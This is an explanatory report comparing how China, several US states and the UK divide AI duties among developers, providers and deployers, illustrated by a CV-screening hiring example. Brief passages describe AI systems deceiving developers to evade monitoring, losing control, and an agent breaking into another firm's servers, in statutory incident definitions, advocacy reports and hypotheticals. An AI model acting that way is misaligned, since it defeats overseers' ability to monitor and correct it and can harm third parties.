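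The December 2025 draft would also have barred providers from training on users' conversations without separate consent. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* argued that this would make such data almost impossible to obtain. Regulators softened the rule in the final text, which requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information in the conversations. Geopolitechs also found it unclear whether a general chatbot could count as a companion. The exclusions in the final text help, but it still isn't obvious when a general chatbot's provider would come under the companion rules if, for example, a user confides in it every night.

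### Progress towards a general AI law

An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added a clause on AI. The clause commits the state to improving ethical norms, monitoring and assessing risks, and strengthening safety oversight. It creates no new role for developers or service providers, though it could provide a basis for later rules.

China's government has planned a general AI law since at least 2023, when the State Council, China's cabinet, intended to send a draft to the legislature by the end of the year. In its plan of May 2026, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" but gave no date. On 4 November, the day after a briefing by the state planning agency, the news site Caixin (财新网) reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that work on the law would accelerate but that China still had no national law specifically on AI. The legislature's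 Standing Committee was meeting that week, but its proposed agenda included no bill on AI, according to *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议于11月2日至6日在北京举行* (2026), published by Yicai (第一财经).

The scholars' draft by Zhang and colleagues is only a proposal, but it would divide duties quite differently from the present rules. It would apply to developing AI in China as well as to providing and using it, so A would have duties before it offered any service. Developers and providers would both have to take reasonable measures against discrimination. Providers would have to tell users about a product's limits and risks, and developers would have to help them. If an AI product might significantly affect a person's rights, that person could ask for an explanation, reject a decision made by AI alone, and have the provider redo it with human involvement. In the hiring example, D would apparently make those requests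 to B, since the draft makes the AI's provider responsible for handling them, not the employer.

DLA Piper describes official Chinese draft ethics guidelines from April 2026 that address developers, service providers and users separately. Developers would keep audit logs and set up ways to recall a system after an incident, providers would assess ethical effects, and users would keep exercising their own judgement. As guidelines, they would not be binding.

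### The hiring example in China

Suppose B sells its CV tool online to Chinese employers, and the tool calls A's filed model through an interface. A is a provider. B probably is too, because employers can be users and the authorities interpret "the public" broadly. B must take measures against discrimination, sign an agreement with C and protect the personal information in the CVs. It is less clear whether B must also register. A tool that ranks job applicants is hardly a channel for public opinion, but "public opinion" can be interpreted so broadly that a cautious firm would ask its local CAC office.

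C is a user, so it must use the service lawfully and respect other people's rights, and it can complain to the authorities if the service breaks the rules. The generative AI rules do not require C to train its recruiters, keep logs or tell D about the tool. The AI Act will require deployers to do all three.

D has no role when B sells only to employers, because B's user is then C. The 2022 rules cover ranking algorithms and require an explanation when one greatly affects users' rights and interests. If B ran a job site on which D had an account, D would be a user too. B would have to tell D that it used an algorithm, and D would have a good argument that B must explain a low ranking.

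Suppose C downloads A's model, builds its own screening tool and lets only its recruiters use it. Under the AI Act, C would be both provider and deployer of a high-risk system. In China, Article 2 excludes C from the Interim Measures, so C has no duty under them to file the tool, check its training data or take steps against discrimination. C must still follow employment law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which has rules on automated decisions.

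If C then puts a chatbot on its careers page to interview applicants, it becomes a provider because it is offering generative AI to the public. D would be a user of the chatbot and could complain about it to the authorities. But if C's recruiters fed the interview into their internal screening tool, the ranking used to decide D's application would still be outside the Measures.

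## What do US state frontier laws require of model developers?

California, New York and Illinois each have a law regulating the companies that train the largest AI models. Unlike China's generative AI rules, these laws apply to a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, but they place no duties on the firms that later build on the model or use it.

*California Senate Bill 53* (State of California, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as going significantly further than the other two laws because it requires annual outside audits. The New York and Illinois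 laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays its most demanding duties by another year.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

All three statutes define a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only predicts protein shapes would probably fall outside the definition, however much computing its training used.

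The threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The model in the earlier EU calculation, which took 3 × 10^25 operations, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU, but its developer would owe nothing under the state laws. If A trained the same model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, it would cross the line:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

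A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small lab owned by a technology giant counts as large. An independent lab that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue does not, even if its model is the most capable in the world. California's legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

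The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains no cost test, although summaries of the law disagree about whether it has a $100 million one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, but the final version adopted California's scope.

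### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. "Deploy" means something different here than in the EU. A developer deploys a model by making it available to someone else, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A smaller developer's report need only include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company.

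Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, which the statutes define as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

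In California, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York and Illinois, the developer has 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. All three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

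Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. California and Illinois also bar them from retaliating against safety staff who report dangers, but New York's act does not.

### What large frontier developers owe

A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies if so, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents. It must also cover the company's internal use of its models. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The company's transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe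 how far outside evaluators were involved.

None of the statutes specifies how much risk is too much. Each company sets its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can then penalise it for not following them. This spares legislators from writing technical rules that would soon be out of date. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a vague commitment is harder to break.

New York adds a form of registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a statement identifying the company, its main owners and its contacts, and pays a share of the scheme's running costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains a similar requirement that also starts in January 2027, although commentary often treats the requirement as particular to New York.

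From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor any material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but can require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

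The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and accurate statements, but does not have to establish whether the model is safe. A developer that followed a weak framework could therefore pass, though the auditor's assessment of its internal controls might reveal problems.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
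|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
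| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The penalties in the table apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under these provisions. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and New York and the Illinois General Assembly expressly ruled out private lawsuits over violations. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, whereas EU fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

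New York's act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. A could still blame B or C for how they used its model, even though the act imposes no duties on B or C.

### Firms that use or fine-tune a frontier model

Revenue matters only for a company that has trained a frontier model, so a bank with $50 billion in revenue could run its whole business on A's model without becoming a frontier developer. A software firm that sells products built on A's model to millions of people would not become one either.

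Fine-tuning is harder to classify. Under all three laws, the computing counted toward the 10^26 threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This stops a company from avoiding the threshold by dividing its training into stages. But it might also mean that anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model, however slightly, has trained a new one, with all of the original developer's computing included in the total.

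California and New York seem to exclude that reading, because they define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. B's fine-tuning on old job applications used far less than that. Illinois omits those words, which makes the broader reading slightly more plausible there. But under that reading, a start-up that spent a few hundred dollars adapting a model would have to publish a transparency report, which would be an odd result.

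On the narrower reading, heavy fine-tuning could produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one developer releases the weights of a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold, and a second company trains it further with 3 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the result appears to be a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. Under the EU's one-third test, the second company would become the provider of the modified model. If it used over 10^26 operations in its own training, it would be a frontier developer in all three states on either reading.

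California could soon change its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update them, but only the legislature can do so.

### SB 53 in its first year

The public has learned little from SB 53's first year. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the frameworks published in 2026 are weak evidence that the law changed companies' behavior. California can now fine a large developer for departing from its framework, but by early December the state had apparently announced no fines under the law and published no figures on incidents.

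Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries from January 2027, but these will anonymise and combine the information, so readers may not learn which company had which incident. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements its frontier AI law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

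Even complete figures could leave out many of the incidents in 2026. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders about incidents that summer involving multiple AI agents, and complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Many such incidents might not meet SB 53's definition. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack by an AI model as one cause of catastrophic risk, but the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. If an agent broke into another firm's servers, hurt nobody and caused $5 million in damage, its developer would probably not have to report it, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the definition describes.

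### The federal contest

Much of the dispute in Washington is over whether the federal government or the states should regulate developers. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge in court state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. He also called for legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 came into force three weeks later as planned.

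Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that a later White House framework for legislation would stop states from regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. In the hiring example, the federal government would regulate how A trains its model, while states could apply their general consumer and anti-fraud laws to what B and C do with it.

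A discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, draws a similar line. It would override state laws on developing AI for three years, but not those on using it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The wording could override all three frontier laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also contains its own frontier requirements, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The line between development and use is unclear for a firm like B, which develops a product by using someone else's model, so Colorado's duties on toolmakers could fall on either side.

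Obernolte and Trahan then backed a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July 2026 and revised in November. It would keep the main duties on developers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the requirements in the July version depend on the developer's size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. These resemble the duties in Illinois but would be uniform nationwide. The sponsors say they want to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

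Lawyers disagree about how much of a patchwork exists. Levi and colleagues see one emerging, whereas Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as similar enough to have created a national standard in practice. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also finds that all three share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The second view seems more accurate for frontier developers. A company can write one framework, report every incident within 72 hours, and then handle the extra filings and the Illinois audit. That is a modest burden for a firm with over $500 million in revenue, though it would grow if more states added their own variations.

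The states have also planned for federal rules. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of their own, although New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept federal compliance in place of its whole act, but only if the federal rules also require equivalent audits. Congress could therefore reduce duplication without overriding state law. The advocacy groups that wrote to the Senate want Congress to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. They also want the government, not the companies, to set safety standards, which none of the three state laws provides for.

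By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Companies have also drafted bills. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and argued that it might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates also criticised the draft.

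A Senate draft centers on a duty of care, which generally means an obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. SB 53's findings mention the need for developers to take "due care", but its operative sections don't require it. A court enforcing SB 53 would therefore look at whether A published accurate documents and followed its framework. Under a duty of care, the court could decide that the framework itself was inadequate.

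The newest proposal is the SAFE AI outline, which Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It still has to be turned into a bill. None of these proposals had become law by early December, so the state laws remain the main binding rules on frontier developers in the United States.

### Developer A in the hiring example

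Suppose A has $2 billion in revenue and starts training its model, which will take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, in 2028, with no federal override in place. A is a large frontier developer from the first day of training. It must have a published framework in all three states. If it develops or operates the model even partly in New York or Illinois, it must already have filed its statement in that state. In Illinois, an auditor must also check its compliance every year.

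When A gives B access to the model, A must publish a transparency report. B can read the report like anyone else and may find that A restricts the model's use in hiring. If B ignores the restriction, it may breach its contract with A, but it doesn't violate any of the three laws. These laws also don't require A to test how the model ranks job applicants, or to tell B if it ranks older people lower. D's rejection, even if unfair, falls far short of a catastrophic risk.

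Suppose B's engineers are the first to notice signs that the model is deceiving A's monitoring systems. B may report this to the states as a member of the public, but it has no duty to do so or to warn A. In California, A's 15 days to report begin only when A discovers the incident. If A reports it, none of the three laws requires A to tell B or C, which may still be using the same model to screen applicants.

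## How do US state consumer-protection laws divide duties between developers and deployers?

Some US states also regulate AI through consumer-protection and privacy law. These laws apply when a business uses software to make decisions about people or to talk to them, regardless of how much computing went into the model. They can therefore cover firm B and employer C, which the frontier laws leave out. Colorado is the main example because it gives developers and deployers separate duties. It has passed two such laws and repealed the first before it took effect.

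### Colorado's 2024 Act

The first law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, which the National Law Review describes as those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and legal services. Developers and deployers both had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful impact as well as unlawful treatment, so a careless company could have broken the law without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

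The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the steps a company had to follow to be presumed to have used reasonable care. A developer had to give deployers the information needed to assess the system's impact, publish a statement about its systems and how it managed their risks, and tell the attorney general and known deployers about discrimination risks within 90 days of discovering them. A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. It also had to notify consumers, let them correct their data, and offer an appeal to a human where technically feasible.

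B and C would therefore both have had reason to check whether the CV tool ranked older people lower. Some of their work would have overlapped, but B could test the tool on data from many employers, while only C could see how it affected C's own applicants.

### How the repeal happened

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the Act would drive companies away from Colorado. In August 2025, legislators postponed the Act's effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). A task force that the governor had convened then spent about six months working on a replacement.

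Federal pressure grew during the same months. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the Act as "excessive State regulation". On 9 April 2026, the AI developer xAI sued to block the Act, arguing that it is unconstitutional. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) described this as the department's first intervention in a case against state AI rules.

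The Justice Department (2026) argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups such as races and sexes, and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

All three parties asked the court to pause the case on the day the Justice Department intervened. Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The Colorado House Democrats said the bill would enact many of the task force's recommendations. The task force had started work months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the repeal.

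### What the 2026 Act requires instead

SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It keeps the developer and deployer roles but removes the duty of care that both previously owed.

| | 2024 Act (never in force) | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI makes the decision or is a substantial factor in it | Software output materially influences the decision |
| Both parties | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No such duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
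| Developer | Information for impact assessments; public statement; reports of discrimination risks | Documents on uses, training data, limitations and monitoring; notice of material updates |
| Deployer | Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review, notice, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation, correction, human review |
| Enforcement of these duties | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

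The duty to give notice of updates matters for software that changes often. If B releases a version that penalizes employment gaps more heavily, and knows or should know that this is likely to change the rankings materially, it must tell C within a reasonable time. But if the change comes from an update to A's model, B has to notice the change before telling C.

The Act also requires a human reviewer to have the training and authority to override the decision, to look at primary evidence such as the CV itself, and not to simply default to the software's output. D can have a wrong date corrected, but the right to correction does not cover scores or predictions. Both companies must keep records for three years.

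The new Act doesn't require anyone to test the tool for discrimination before using it. B must disclose the risks it knows about, so it has little reason to look for more. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked whether developers should have to disclose their test results, or admit that they had done no tests. Such a rule would help employers choose between tools, but it would not require B to run any tests.

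### When does software "materially influence" a decision?

The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or narrowing the options. The Act does not cover clerical uses, such as a tool that only summarises CVs for a recruiter, but it may apply if the tool also scores them.

It is hard to decide whether a factor is de minimis when a recruiter sees a ranking and also reads the CVs. In August 2026, the Department of Law proposed two possible standards. Under the first, a factor would be de minimis only if its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental. Under the second, it would be de minimis if it was not a substantial factor, which is close to the test in the repealed Act. The department chose the second for its October draft, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's response, *Comments on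 the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026).

Under both August versions, the law presumes that the ranking materially influenced the decision if the tool ranks D low, C rejects D, and either the recruiter sees the ranking or C uses it to decide which CVs the recruiter sees. Under the second standard, C can rebut this presumption by showing that a recruiter with enough knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the rejection. C might succeed if its recruiter carefully read every CV, but it has no such evidence if the recruiter read only the top twenty and D came fiftieth.

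Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, and the presumption could discourage some employers from having people review the results. But C knows how its recruiters worked and D does not, so it makes sense for C to produce the evidence. If C succeeds, however, D loses the right to an explanation and a review under the Act.

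The Act excludes technology, such as a general chatbot, that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid that use. If C's recruiter pastes forty CVs into such a chatbot and asks for the best five, the exclusion probably fails because C intends to use the answer in a hiring decision. C would then be a deployer, but the chatbot's maker would owe C no documents because it never marketed or licensed the chatbot for that purpose.

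### Who pays for discrimination

D can sue both B and C under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. SB 26-189 requires the court to divide fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed to the violation. The 2024 Act had no such rule. It placed the same duty of care on developers and deployers, so both could have breached it through the same tool, but it did not make them jointly liable for an applicant's damages.

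Suppose a court awards D $100,000 for age discrimination. It finds B 60% at fault because B's tool marked down applicants with long careers, and C 40% at fault because C's recruiters relied only on the ranking.

B pays 0.60 × $100,000 = $60,000

C pays 0.40 × $100,000 = $40,000

If B has gone bankrupt, D may collect only C's $40,000 share and lose the other $60,000. Under joint and several liability, D could collect the full $100,000 from C, and C would have to try to recover $60,000 from B. The Act does not create joint and several liability, though it preserves any that existing law allows.

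If B sold the tool only for ranking warehouse applicants and C used it to choose managers, B would owe nothing, because it is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. C would probably owe the whole $100,000. Any one of those grounds is enough, so B could still be liable if its contract allowed the tool only for warehouse jobs but B advertised it for choosing managers.

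B can't use a contract to make C pay B's share either, because the Act voids clauses that shift liability for a company's own part in discrimination. However, a developer that supplied the required documents can still use a contract to protect itself against liability for uses it never intended. Both companies can buy insurance.

### Reactions and unfinished rules

Supporters present the Act as a compromise. Senate president James Coleman said that it protected consumers and was reasonable for businesses to comply with, according to the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Davis Polk notes that it drops many of the old law's most controversial parts, including impact assessments and the duty of care.

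The debate has since moved to the attorney general's rules. Business groups want more time to comply and fear conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. Crenshaw also objects to a proposal that deployers name every source of an applicant's personal data, including those their vendors used. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer groups want stronger rules.

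The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. He held a hearing on 26 October but had apparently not published final rules by early December. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has said it will at first focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

It is also unclear whether the state can enforce the Act from the first day. In the April motion, quoted by StateScoop, the attorney general said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act or any replacement until the rulemaking ended. Proskauer says the resulting court order prohibits enforcement of the law, while Jenner & Block describes an agreement not to enforce it against xAI. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still suspended in early October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*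 (2026) warned in May that xAI's case could delay the Act itself. However, much of the Justice Department's argument no longer applies, because the new Act does not require companies to prevent unequal outcomes.

### California, Texas and Utah

California's rules on automated decisions also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They are part of the state's privacy law and place their main duties on the business that uses the tool. They cover only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado has no such size limit (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

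The California rules apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must understand the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions resemble the evidence that would rebut the presumption in Colorado's draft rules, so the two states' requirements may end up more similar than their statutes suggest.

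Where the California rules apply, they can give people more control. The business must explain the tool before using it and offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. It need not offer either for a tool that only assesses an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the tool works and does not unlawfully discriminate. C might therefore have to tell D about the tool but not offer an opt-out or appeal.

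Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, bars both developers and deployers from building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent. If B's tool ranks older applicants lower by accident, neither B nor C breaks this law, though federal and state employment law still applies. The intent requirement avoids the Justice Department's objection to Colorado's first Act, but it also means that the Texas law does little about accidental bias, which seems the more likely problem in a CV tool.

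Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, in force since May 2024, mainly requires disclosure. A business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must say so if someone clearly asks. Members of licensed professions must disclose their use of it in certain high-risk interactions even if no one asks. The duty falls on the business that deals with the consumer, not on the model's developer, and the business can't defend itself by blaming the AI for its output. In 2025, legislators narrowed the disclosure rules and postponed the law's expiry to July 2027. D never interacts with B's tool, so the Utah law would not require C to mention it.

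### The hiring example in Colorado

Suppose that C uses B's tool in Denver in March 2027, that the state can enforce the Act, and that the final rules match the August draft. If A's model counts as covered technology, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would make B a "midstream developer". B would then have to make a reasonable effort to get A's documents and pass them on to C. But A has to write those documents only if it offered its model for decisions like hiring, so B might not be able to get any.

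Employer C posts a notice on its careers page and rejects applicant D. C's explanation must include the main reasons for the rejection, D's score and how much the score counted. Under the draft, a vague reference to C's internal standards would not be enough. D discovers that the tool misread a graduation date, asks C to correct it and requests a human review. If C replies that reviewing 4,000 rejected applications is not commercially reasonable, D can only complain to the attorney general.

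If a staffing agency ran the tool and C relied on the tool's ranking, it is unclear whether the agency or C would owe D the explanation. The Department of Law asked the public that question in August.

Suppose C later alters B's tool to choose which employees to lay off, a purpose B never intended. In the EU, C could become the provider of the altered tool. In Colorado, B would no longer be the tool's developer because C changed its intended use. C probably would not become the developer either, because it uses the tool only internally. C would still have to notify its employees and explain its decisions, but nobody would have to document the altered tool's limitations.

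## Who carries AI duties in the United Kingdom, where existing regulators are in charge?

The United Kingdom has no general AI law, so no statute classifies firms as developers, providers or deployers. Existing regulators apply existing laws to AI, so the duties fall on whichever party those laws already name, usually the firm that uses AI or sells a product containing it.

### Five principles and no new roles

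This approach comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (an official statement of policy). It asked regulators to apply five principles, which Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation?* lists:

- safety, security and robustness, meaning that a system should work reliably and resist attack;
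- appropriate transparency and explainability, so that people know when an organisation is using AI and can make sense of the results;
- fairness, which includes respecting people's legal rights;
- accountability and governance, meaning that someone is clearly responsible for the system;
- contestability and redress, so that people can challenge a harmful decision.

The principles are not law, so no regulator can fine a firm for breaching the fairness principle itself. A regulator can act only if the firm has broken a law that the regulator enforces, such as data protection law. The department considered how to divide responsibility along the AI supply chain, but decided not to change the existing division at that stage.

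In February 2024, the UK government's response to the white paper consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, kept the principles non-statutory. Ministers accepted that AI would eventually need binding requirements, but would legislate only when "confident that it's the right thing to do", according to a summary co-written by Oli Jones.

Labour has largely kept the approach of relying on existing regulators since it won power in July 2024. In January 2026, the government wrote to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI, a minister told the House of Lords in June (Hansard, 2026). The letters gave the regulators no new powers.

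Self-driving cars are an exception because the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a new role for the company responsible for how a car drives itself.

### Who owes the duties in each sector

A bank that buys a tool to score loan applicants is responsible to the Financial Conduct Authority for how it treats them, and it can't transfer that responsibility to the supplier by contract. The bank therefore has to get enough information from the supplier to satisfy the regulator. The Treasury can place a supplier under the financial regulators' direct oversight by designating it as critical to the financial system, but this oversight doesn't cover ordinary software firms.

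The manufacturer carries the main duties for medical devices. A company that makes software for finding tumours in scans must meet the device rules before selling it, and answers to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. This resembles the EU's treatment of providers. But if a doctor asks a general chatbot about a scan, the chatbot's developer probably isn't a device manufacturer, because it did not intend the chatbot for medical use. The doctor and the hospital remain responsible for the patient's care.

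An employer that screens applicants with AI must obey equality law and data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can fine the employer for misusing personal data. The usual remedy for discrimination is for the applicant to sue.

### What binds a developer that serves no regulated sector?

A developer that sells access to its model only to software companies is still subject to general law, including copyright, contract and competition law. Data protection law also applies if the developer trained the model on personal information.

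Some of these laws can be demanding. Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, told the Lords in June that Google was giving publishers more control over how it uses their work, after the competition regulator acted on Google's search service. But those requirements bind Google because of its power in search, so a rival with an equally capable model and no search engine would not have the same duties.

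None of this general law specifically requires A to test a model for dangerous capabilities, publish a safety framework or report that it has lost control of a model. If A were a large frontier developer selling in both the UK and California, only California would require it to publish a framework and report some incidents.

### When does online safety law cover a chatbot?

The Online Safety Act 2023 places most of its duties on providers of search engines and of services where users encounter content from other users. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot service if, for example, users can share the chatbots they create or the service searches several websites. A companion app that chats privately with one person and never searches the web could fall outside the Act.

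In February 2026, the government promised to close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. The firm that provides the service would still carry those duties. A start-up that built a companion chatbot on A's model would have to deal with illegal content itself, much as in China.

Ministers have also made it illegal to use AI to create intimate images of people without their consent. The law applies to the person who makes the image, so it can cover someone at home, unlike the EU's ban on use.

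### Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute

The government deals with frontier developers mainly through the AI Security Institute, which it founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, developers agreed at that year's Bletchley Park summit to submit new models to the institute. In May 2024, the committee said the next government should name any developer that failed to do so, though the only penalty would have been bad publicity.

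The institute has more than 100 technical specialists and, by June 2026, had tested over 30 models. It examines whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, and whether people could lose control of it. It shares its findings with the developer and with national security agencies. The government says that Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their safeguards as a result.

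AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary arrangement before MPs in July, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He attributed the institute's access to "capability, not statute", saying that companies cooperate because it is good at testing. He knew of no country outside the United States that had obtained access before release by law, and said the UK had it without such a law. He did not rule out a statutory basis later, and he acknowledged that the UK could not stop a release.

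Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration, and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because it had so little time to test them. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models. Both could be right, since a developer can grant access before release but leave too little time for testing.

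British access to advanced models also depends on the US government. The committee's chair said in July that the United States had recently delayed access to some of them. In October, Narayan told Parliament that the UK government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to retain access (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then, the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

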